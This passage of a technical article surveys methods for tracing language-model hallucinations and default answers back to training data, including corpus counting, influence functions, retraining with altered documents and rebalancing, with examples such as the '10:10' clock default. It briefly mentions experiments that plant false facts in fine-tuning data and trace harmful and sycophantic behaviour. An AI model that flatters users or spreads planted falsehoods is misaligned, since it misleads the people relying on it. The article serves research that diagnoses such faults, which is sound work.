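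The researchers obtained their correlation of 0.72 with OLMo-7B by counting how often each phrase and its falsehood appear in the same document in Dolma, the model's public corpus. Dolma has about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. In documents that long, the words of a phrase may be pages apart and unrelated to the false answer, so some of the counted co-occurrences are probably accidental.

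### Search trillions of words for a match

Once investigators have a phrase, they need to find it in the corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made this fast with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

- cat saw the dog
- dog
- saw the dog
- the cat saw the dog
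- the dog

Both occurrences of "the" are next to each other in the list. In a corpus of any size, all occurrences of a phrase form one block, so the program can count them from the positions of the first and last entries. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

Such counts can test a suspected default. If a phrase occurs 10,000 times and the suspected answer follows it 9,000 times, that answer is nine times as common after the phrase as all the others combined. However, the search is literal, so "born in Paris" and "a native of Paris" are counted separately, and an investigator who counts only one of them may badly misjudge the skew.

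Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on this kind of index that starts from the model's answer instead of a phrase. It works for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, meaning those made of many or rare tokens. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23.
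3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the whole answer.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, including those used in fine-tuning, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. When GPT-4o rated the results for relevance from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50.

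Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. A model may have learned a statement from thousands of other documents, many worded differently, so deleting the matching one would change nothing. A false answer can also contain phrases that appear in accurate documents. If OLMo said that the Association for Computing Machinery had elected Sarita Adve, the tool might find the society's name in many accurate documents about other people.

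Steps 2 and 3 can also obscure training-distribution artefacts. Step 2 discards ordinary wording, which default answers often use. Step 3 is limited to ten documents, so it doesn't show whether a stretch of text occurs eleven times or a million. To measure a skew, the investigator has to return to the counts.

### Resemblance and support

A document can closely resemble a model's answer without containing the fact the answer states. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how often search methods mistake such a document for one that contains the fact. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented things and trained nine open models on them, so they knew which article each answer came from. They also trained the models on "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the test questions.

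The best of eleven ordinary search methods placed a correct source among its first ten results for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained to reject the anti-documents reached 52.2%, so almost half of its searches failed even with a known set of sources. Both figures are averages over plain questions and disguised ones, such as questions inside a role-play.

Some tools with "attribution" in their description do not search the training data. *HART* (2026), for example, describes a method that matches hallucinated passages with outside evidence. This can help correct a false answer but does not show where the model learned it.

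### Estimate which documents moved the answer

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which asks how training data shaped the model's behaviour. The surest way to establish a contribution is to train the model again without the document, but nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

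influence(*d*, *a*) = −∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *d* is a training document, *a* is the model's answer to a given prompt, and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L*(*d*) determines how training on the document would move the model's parameters, and ∇*L*(*a*) measures how strongly the loss on the answer depends on each parameter. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, extra weight on a document moves the parameters less, and *H*⁻¹ accounts for this. The result estimates how the loss on the answer would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. A negative number means the document makes the answer more likely.

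In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the document's gradient is (3, 1) and the answer's is (2, −1). Without the Hessian, the influence is −(3 × 2 − 1 × 1) = −5. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter, the influence is −(3 × 2 ÷ 4 − 1 × 1) = −0.5, a tenth as large. A poor estimate of the curvature can therefore change the result greatly.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries and each document's gradient has 8 billion, so researchers must approximate both. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large neural networks.

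### Documents that state a fact often have less influence

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. Their version, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and replaces the Hessian with an estimate based on the sizes of the gradients. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because long passages with large gradients would otherwise dominate the ranking.

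They used 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in, and ran two tests on each method. First, they checked whether a passage stating the fact appeared among the top ten results. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average change over the top ten passages.

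| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Search by meaning (Gecko) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradients without scaling or Hessian | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the answer more than twice as much. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

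Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured influence. A finished model has already learned from the passages that state a fact, so training it on one again may change it little, even if that passage contributed a lot the first time. The test also suits gradient methods, because the effect of a small training step depends on how well the two gradients align, which is close to what TrackStar calculates.

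The influential passages suggest that the gap is also partly real. Many of them mention only the answer or part of a name. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name, much as the models in the surname study guessed a birthplace. Other results look like noise, such as the top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics.

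As models grew and trained for longer, the influential passages more often stated the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on texts that contain the answer.

### Tracing 1,592 wrong answers

Chang and colleagues also traced the wrong answers that the model gave to 1,592 of the questions. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top passages supported the "wrong" answer, and many of these answers were right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key listed comedian, and he is both. An investigator should therefore check the answer key before looking for a cause in the data.

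A much larger share of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. When asked which language "Présent" is in, the model answered English instead of French. One of the top passages was a web page that repeats the notice "this entry is only available in English" and variants of it, some naming other languages. If such notices made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language, the error would be an artefact of the training text, even though that text is true. But Chang and colleagues suspect that TrackStar sometimes ranks repetitive passages highly only because their gradients add up, and one example is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

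If the proportions of the training data cause a false answer, even a perfect ranking of documents by influence might have no obvious source of the error at the top, because each document may be accurate and contribute only slightly.

### Planted errors and faster methods

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed representation-gradient tracing, a method that needs less computation. It uses the model's internal state at one layer instead of the gradient for all parameters. For each training example and each bad answer, it joins two lists of numbers. The first is the state at the last token of the prompt. The second is the gradient that shows how the state at the first token of the answer should change to make the answer more likely. The method then ranks the training examples by how closely their joined lists resemble the one for the bad answer.

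To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 with a planted error. In one version the errors replaced silver (Ag) with sodium (Na), and in the other they replaced Canada with Korea. The models then repeated the error on 78% to 87% of related questions. Of the 50 training examples the method ranked highest, 92% to nearly 100% were planted, compared with 44% to 80% for the best older gradient method in each case. The method can also highlight single tokens, and in one example it marked the "Na" in a sentence about Roman coins.

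These results are weaker evidence about hallucination than they seem. All the planted examples share one false answer, so a keyword search for "Na" might have found them too. Li and colleagues compared their method only with other gradient methods. Similarity to the bad answer also doesn't prove influence, and they did not test influence for these errors by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. The planted statements are also false, so they test whether the method can trace misinformation, not skewed proportions.

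Tracing one answer at a time has another drawback, since the ranking tends to favour documents that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a concept. They took a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a trait, found for instance with a linear probe, and calculated which training examples would strengthen it:

influence(*d*, *v*) = ∇*f*ᵥ(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

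Here *v* is the direction, and *f*ᵥ(*x*) is how strongly the model's state points along *v* for a test input *x*. The signs in the two formulas have different meanings because a higher *f*ᵥ means more of the trait, while a higher loss means a less likely answer.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again, an AI judge rated the model's behaviour less "evil", and concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only checks how far each example's internal state points along the direction was about 20 times faster and often worked nearly as well.

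Concept influence could in principle work for default answers, because a direction for "this object is present" would cover thousands of differently worded captions. However, Kowal and colleagues tested it on harmful and sycophantic behaviour, and it is not yet known whether it can find the source of a hallucination.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested methods that estimate a document's influence by following its effect through every later training step. They repeated the training run but left out one example at the step where the model had seen it, then compared the resulting change in final loss with the estimate.

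The largest correctable error arose because existing methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas most developers train with the AdamW optimiser. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true influence, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Learning rate | Estimate assuming gradient descent | Estimate modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
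| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The remaining error grows with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Pretraining usually has larger steps than these experiments and far more of them, so estimates for documents seen early in pretraining are probably worse. TrackStar partly corrects for the optimiser by using the optimiser's record of gradient sizes, but it uses only the finished model and so doesn't account for how the model changed during training.

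Even an accurate ranking of single documents may not predict the effect of removing many of them. In an experiment discussed by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a small language model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated odd tokens. When the researchers instead discouraged the model from learning a selected 2% of tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. If the same holds for hallucination, whole documents may often be too coarse a unit.

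### Provenance tags learned in training

A developer can also prepare for tracing before training begins. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets its own tag and trained models on every example in two forms. One was the ordinary question and answer, and the other added a special debugging token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer adds the debugging token to a prompt, the model answers and then outputs a dataset's tag.

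On new questions from the five datasets, the tag was right 95.9% of the time for Llama-3-8B and 95.7% for Qwen-3-8B. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%. When Mo and colleagues turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, methods that compare the wording of answers failed, but the tags remained mostly correct.

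The model predicts the tag, so the tag can be wrong like any other output. The model learned to name the dataset that a question and answer most likely belong to, which may not be the one that caused the answer. If a model picked up a false association from general web text and repeats it when asked about a medicine, it may well name the medical dataset, because medical questions usually came from there. The tests would not reveal this error, because they counted a tag as correct if it matched the dataset that supplied the question.

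### Access, cost and what each method can show

| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase tracing | Ability to query the model | 512 varied prompts per error, plus tests | Which words in the prompt trigger the falsehood |
| Infini-gram | The corpus | About two days on one 128-processor machine to index 1.4 trillion tokens | How often a phrase, or a phrase and an answer, occur |
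| OLMoTrace | The corpus and the answer | 40 TB of fast storage | Which documents share wording with the answer |
| TrackStar | The corpus and the model's parameters | 87 TB of stored gradients for 160 billion tokens | Which passages probably make the answer more likely |
| Representation-gradient tracing | The fine-tuning data and the model's internal states | 22 minutes in a test on Llama-2-7B, against 20 hours for influence functions | Which fine-tuning examples resemble the error internally |
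| Concept influence | The fine-tuning data and the model's parameters | About 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, or 1 minute with the shortcut | Which examples strengthen a general trait |
| DebugLM | Control over training | A second version of every training example | Which dataset an answer most resembles |

The compute requirements come from different models and hardware, so they indicate only the scale. Phrase tracing followed by counting is usually the most useful combination for a suspected artefact, and it takes little compute. Gradient methods become worthwhile when the counts show no skew, because they can find influential documents that share almost no wording with the answer.

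### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders can see neither the parameters nor the training data of most commercial models. The missing parameters are the smaller problem. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on the same data as the original and calculated influence in the substitutes. This worked fairly well when the substitute came from the same architecture family as the original, even if its size differed. It failed when the architecture was different, even if they trained the substitute to imitate the original's outputs.

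All of these experiments required access to the training data. Investigators cannot rank candidate documents without a list of them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but investigators cannot use a summary to count how often a phrase appears in the data.

Phrase tracing still works, as the GPT-4o example shows. The investigator can then count the phrase in a public corpus as a stand-in for the model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three Common Crawl snapshots of the web taken between January and March 2025. Its compressed index is 44% the size of the text, while an ordinary suffix array is several times the size of the text. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

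Developers commonly start from Common Crawl, but they filter it, remove duplicates, give some sources more weight and add private text. Counts from public corpora therefore only estimate what a model could have been trained on. They are most convincing when the skew is too large for any plausible filtering to reverse. Finding the same error in an open model such as OLMo, whose corpus is available, strengthens the case, although the two models may have learned the error from different sources.

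Text search is less useful for tracing errors about images. The caption of a watch advertisement rarely mentions that the hands show ten past ten, so a count of "10:10" in captions would miss most of the photographs that could have taught a model to default to that time. Finding them would require reading the clocks in the training images with a tool that does not itself default to 10:10.

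## Change the data and train again

Retraining is the strongest test of whether training data caused an error. The investigator changes the suspected documents, repeats the training and checks whether the model's answers change. Counts show only an association, and influence estimates only predict what retraining would do. If two training runs differ only in their data, and the resulting models differ more than models from repeated runs on the same data normally do, the data caused the difference.

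### What retraining needs

Full training runs are rarely affordable. The developers of the Pythia models estimated in *Pythia* (2023) that covering 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. Investigators therefore often repeat only a short stretch of training, which requires:

- a checkpoint, meaning a copy of the model's parameters saved just before that stretch
- the optimiser state at the same point, because Adam, for example, scales each update using running averages of earlier gradients
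- the training data in their original order
- enough computing power to repeat each condition several times.

Repeating training runs matters because training involves chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. An investigator who compares one original run with one altered run cannot tell whether either is an exception.

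### Removing 30% of a corpus

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted relevant training documents before they turned to retraining. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both its main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The counts were rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

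People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. This makes it less likely that questions about rare facts are simply harder, although reading an answer is a different task from recalling it.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered copy of the web. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that matched those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model had also done poorly on them.

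The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. But a less trained model would probably do worse on those questions too, so this does not separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of less training. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the corpus, would have shown how much of the drop came from having less text.

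### Repeating a few hundred steps of OLMo 2

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a cheaper procedure and tried it on the open OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It has three stages:

1. **Select test items.** They used facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They chose those that the model first got right at a particular checkpoint and still got right at every checkpoint they examined up to a much later one, which excludes many lucky guesses.
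2. **Match documents to the items.** In the stretch of data just before that checkpoint, they found the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact (Greece and Athens). In a more drastic version, they took every document that mentions either.
3. **Alter the documents and retrain.** They replaced the matched documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch, then resumed training from the previous checkpoint. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the original.

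They did this for two stretches of each model's training, 500 steps long for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The table shows how much of each stretch they replaced.

| Model and training steps | Both entities: documents | Both entities: tokens | Either entity: documents | Either entity: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
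| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Replacing the documents that mention both entities lowered accuracy in every case, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Replacing every document that mentions either entity suppressed learning completely.

When the researchers instead moved documents containing both entities forward from the next stretch, the model got more of the facts right early, though not all of them.

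### Controls and chance

The more drastic replacement changed up to half of the text, which could have damaged the model in general. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore also tested the model on all the facts they had not targeted, and its accuracy hardly changed. This control is useful but somewhat insensitive, because it includes facts the model had not yet learned and so could not lose.

In another check, they replaced the matched documents with ones that state the same type of fact about other entities. These had a similar effect to unrelated documents, so the matched documents' effect depended on the particular pair of entities, not the type of sentence.

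Nadkarni and colleagues trained five times in each condition, including on the unaltered data. Even runs with the same checkpoint, data and order gave different results, which they attribute to the way training is split across processors. For their multiple-choice experiments, they selected questions that the original checkpoint had answered correctly, but identical reruns answered only 78.0% to 89.8% of them correctly on average. An investigator who compared one altered run with the original checkpoint could therefore mistake a drop of 10 to 20 points for an effect of the data. The researchers avoided this by comparing altered runs with the average of the unaltered reruns.

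### Why much of the learning survived

Documents that mention both entities evidently help a model learn a fact, but other text helps too. The model had already trained on earlier data, which the researchers left unchanged. It may also combine information from several documents, none of which mentions both entities.

A more finely controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed 500 facts in different ways. They then tested the model on these facts in Persian, offering one right answer and four wrong ones. The wrong answers were either similar to the right one, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, or drawn at random from the answers to the same type of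 question.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy, similar wrong answers | Accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences that mention subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without sentences that mention the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
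| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

With similar wrong answers, removing the sentences that mention both entities lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while removing every sentence that mentions the subject lowered it by 14.2 points. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learns associations across neighbouring sentences, so searching sentence by sentence misses part of the evidence.

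The second row is the control that the C4 experiment lacked. The researchers removed almost as much text at random but kept every sentence about the tested facts, and this made no difference. The loss in the other rows therefore came from the content of the removed text, not the amount.

The last column shows why the choice of wrong answers matters. A model can pick an Iranian city for a person with a Persian name without knowing where that person was born. This guess is often right when the wrong answers are random, so an investigator who wants to detect default answers has to include plausible wrong answers.

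### Documents found by search

Many questions have no obvious pair of entities to look for. For each question in three multiple-choice sets, Nadkarni and colleagues instead replaced the 1,000 documents that a search method ranked highest. The two methods were keyword search (BM25) and Dense Passage Retriever, which compares numerical representations of the question and the document. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

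| Questions and model | Same data again | Keyword matches replaced | Dense matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case, but never to the 25% to 28% that a model would score by always choosing the most common answer position. Replacing the keyword matches lowered accuracy more than replacing the dense matches each time. This may be because the keyword matches were more relevant, as GPT-5 judged from a sample, but they also contained more text. For SciQ and the 7B model, they made up 26.0% of the tokens and the dense matches 14.3%, so the comparison does not show which method finds the more important documents.

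Neither method is precise. GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the method. One of the researchers checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 only moderately. A replacement may have a weak effect only because the search missed the important documents.

All these experiments cover the first few thousand steps of training, when the models learned most of the facts. They do not show what the same replacements would do to a finished model.

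### Four ways to change the data

| Design | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Alter tokens | Swap "he" and "she" near the names of professions | Sentences may become false or contradict their surroundings |
| Replace or delete documents | Remove pages that mention Greece and Athens | Other facts, topics and word frequencies, and sometimes the length of training |
| Train from scratch on synthetic facts | Biographies of invented people | The model has little other knowledge, and the wording is more uniform than on the web |
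| Continue training an existing model | Add Persian text to an English model | Earlier knowledge interferes, and recent data may count for more |

Altering tokens is the most precise design because it leaves the rest of the document unchanged. But changing "born in Florence" to "born in Siena" in a text about Dante adds a falsehood to the training data, so the experiment tests misinformation instead of skewed proportions. An edit may also be too small to have a measurable effect.

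Replacing a document removes everything in it, including facts the investigator did not mean to touch. The replacement can also have its own effects. In the Persian experiment, neutral sentences that kept the subject's name lowered accuracy more than deletion did. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shallow association with the name, or that the repeated sentences did harm.

Synthetic facts let the investigator set every frequency and guarantee that every statement is true, but the results may not carry over to large models trained on the web. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Hubble* by inserting texts into a real web corpus of 100 or 500 billion tokens. They assigned each text at random to appear between 0 and 256 times, then trained otherwise matching models with and without the insertions. Random assignment matters because frequent facts usually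 differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being simpler or about famous people.

The *Hubble* models (1 or 8 billion parameters) memorized a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger of two training corpora. An experiment on a small corpus can therefore exaggerate the effect that the same number of examples would have in a large one. The models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. This is a problem for experiments that use continued training, because the altered data come last and may have more influence than if they were spread throughout pretraining.

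Several experiments can share one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten while training a model on 210 billion tokens, of which they changed 1.8%. The model's average accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions was 55.15%, against 55.51% for the same model trained without the experiments. Because one experiment could affect another, before the run they continued training an existing checkpoint on the data for one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all ten. They found no interference. When they applied the same check to benchmarks, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. Two suspected defaults about similar subjects should therefore not share a run.

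### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Deletion can also fail to reveal a cause. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four open models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence estimates to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, and kept the data in the same order in every run. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples could make the models decline much more or much less often, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

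Deleting a few examples may have little effect because many others teach the same behaviour. If so, the deleted documents could still have contributed to an error that persists after their removal. Similarly, a strong effect from rewriting examples shows that changing them is an effective way to teach the model something new, but doesn't prove that the originals caused the behaviour.

### Losing a right answer and gaining a particular wrong one

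Most of these experiments measure whether a model loses a correct answer, which doesn't show why it gives a particular false one. If a model no longer names Athens after a change in its data, it might name Thessaloniki every time, which would look like a default answer, but it might also pick a different city each time or answer "I don't know".

The pronoun experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues comes closer. The model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". It has only two choices, so if it wrongly picks the designer, it also gives the stereotyped answer. The researchers selected sentences on which OLMo 2 made this kind of error, swapped the pronouns in documents that mention the professions, and retrained. This changed less than 1% of the tokens and reduced the bias in both models.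 However, they measured bias as the difference in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, which also shrinks if the model starts to get the stereotyped ones wrong. Each test had only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences.

In their surname study, Wang and colleagues measured false answers directly by asking models about invented people absent from the training data and recording how often the answer was the one linked to the surname. This happened more often as the link in the data became stronger, both in models trained from scratch and in an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, that they trained further on the biographies. The experiment shows how models answer when the data contains no true answer, but it does not show a default displacing a fact in the training data. Tong and colleagues did vary a competing association in their graded-exposure experiment, but they measured shifts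 in preference and not false answers.

Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer is also misleading. Suppose a change in the data lowers the probability of the right answer from 40% to 10% and leaves the suspected default at 15%. The default is now more probable than the right answer, but the model is no more likely to give the default than before.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how large such distortions can be. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. In 87.4% of cases, the largest model in this test gave the correct solution a higher probability than the error it had been trained on. But when he included every error his program could have produced, the correct solution had only 59.0% of the total probability. A model that reproduced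 the frequencies in its data would give it 50%. An investigator should therefore record the whole set of possible answers, preferably of equal length, because shorter texts tend to receive more probability.

### An experiment on a particular falsehood

A better test would change which falsehood the data favour and leave the evidence for the truth alone. It could use invented clubs whose members each live in one city:

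1. Invent 200 clubs with 100 members each, and assign two cities, A and B, to each club at random.
2. In every club, make ten members exceptions who live in neither city. Write the sentences about them once and use the same ones in every version of the data.
3. In the first version, let 80 of the other 90 members live in A for half of the clubs and in B for the other half. Swap the two halves in the second version. In a third version, spread the 90 members evenly over many cities.
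4. Insert each version into the same ordinary training text, in the same places, and train the same model on it several times.
5. Ask where each exception lives, and record whether the answer is the right city, A, B, another city or "I don't know".

Every statement is true within its own version, and the swap keeps the amount of text and the overall frequency of each city about the same. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

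| Where most members live | Right city | A | B | Another city or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 38% | 2% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 38% | 10% |
| Evenly spread | 60% | 4% | 4% | 32% |

Accuracy is the same in the first two rows, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the effect of moving the members from A to B. The effect on the particular falsehood is the difference in how often the model answers A, 38 − 2 = 36 points. The third row shows that the skew also lowers accuracy by ten points.

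If the wrong answers were scattered in all three versions, the more likely explanation would be that the facts about the exceptions were too rare. If the model favoured A in every version, the preference would have come from somewhere else, such as the ordinary text. The investigator could randomly vary the number of sentences describing each exception to see how much evidence a model needs to overcome the default. To test whether the default also overrides the input, the investigator could put an exception's true city in the prompt and ask again.

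The same design would work for the clocks. An investigator could redraw the hands in the training photographs so that most show 8:20, then train the same architecture again. If the new model misread other clocks as 8:20, the photographs would be the cause of the default answer. If it still answered 10:10, the default might come from text or from the vision encoder's earlier training, and the investigator would have to change those data as well.

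## Correct the skew and check what else changed

Once an investigator knows which default answer a model falls back on, an engineer can try to remove it.

| Repair | What speaks for it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the data | It removes the pattern that the model learned | A known skew and enough correctly labelled new examples |
| Add counterfactual examples | A small set can target the inputs on which the default fails | A way to find or make those inputs |
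| Unlearn the false outputs | The model supplies its own examples, and training can be cheap | Labels that show which outputs are false |
| Correct the scores at answer time | It needs no training and is easy to switch off | Access to token probabilities, and extra computation for each answer |

Any of these repairs can lower overall accuracy if the default is usually right and the evidence in the input is weak. In the earlier illustration, the default is right for 90% of inputs, and a slightly unclear photograph favours the true answer 4 to 1. Suppose such photographs point to the right answer 80% of the time. A model whose prior favours the default 9 to 1 always gives the default, so it is right on 90% of inputs but on none of the exceptions. After rebalancing, the model follows the photograph and is right on 80% of both groups, so its accuracy rises on the exceptions but falls by ten percentage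 points overall. With the sharper photographs, which favour the true answer 20 to 1, both models follow the photograph and are right about 95% of the time, so rebalancing does not reduce accuracy.

### Clocks with evenly distributed times

In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin and colleagues tried rebalancing on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They generated 3,900 pictures of instruments with random readings, including clocks with evenly distributed times, and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers per picture, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. A correct reading with the correct unit counted for 90% of the reward, and following the required format counted for the rest.

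The share of clocks that the model read as "10:10" fell from 23.73% to 3.39% for real clocks and from 15.56% to 1.11% for synthetic ones. The model also rounded other readings to multiples of ten less often.

The researchers also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, on the same pictures. The table gives accuracy on all types of instrument.

| Training | Real pictures | Synthetic pictures |
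|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 35.2% |
| Supervised, answers only | 12.5% | 29.7% |
| Supervised, with step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 21.7% |

Supervised training improved accuracy on synthetic pictures but reduced it on real ones, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting. All three runs used the same balanced data, so balanced data alone does not improve accuracy on real instruments. The researchers report the share of "10:10" answers only for the model trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised training may also have removed the "10:10" default while making the model worse in other ways.

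### Better reading or a different expectation?

The model may give "10:10" less often because it reads clocks better, or because it no longer defaults to that time. The percentages correspond to a fall in "10:10" answers from 28 to 4 of the 118 real clocks. If better clock reading were the only cause, most of those 24 answers should have become correct.

The paper does not report accuracy on clocks before and after training. If it rose by 5.1 points, as accuracy on all real instruments did, the model would read six more clocks correctly, a quarter of the 24. The true gain may be smaller, because the largest improvements were on simpler instruments, such as dials with one needle. On this estimate, most of the "10:10" answers became other wrong times, which suggests that the model's expectation changed. But accuracy doesn't count partial improvements, such as when the model reads the hands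 more accurately but still gives 4:35 for 4:30, so the average error in minutes would be a better measure.

A control run could separate the two explanations. An engineer would train the same model on the same number of clocks, with the same rewards, but with most of the clocks set to 10:10. If "10:10" answers to clocks showing other times fell just as far, better reading would be the cause. Another test, which needs no new training run, is to blur images of real clocks until people cannot read them and see whether the trained model still answers "10:10".

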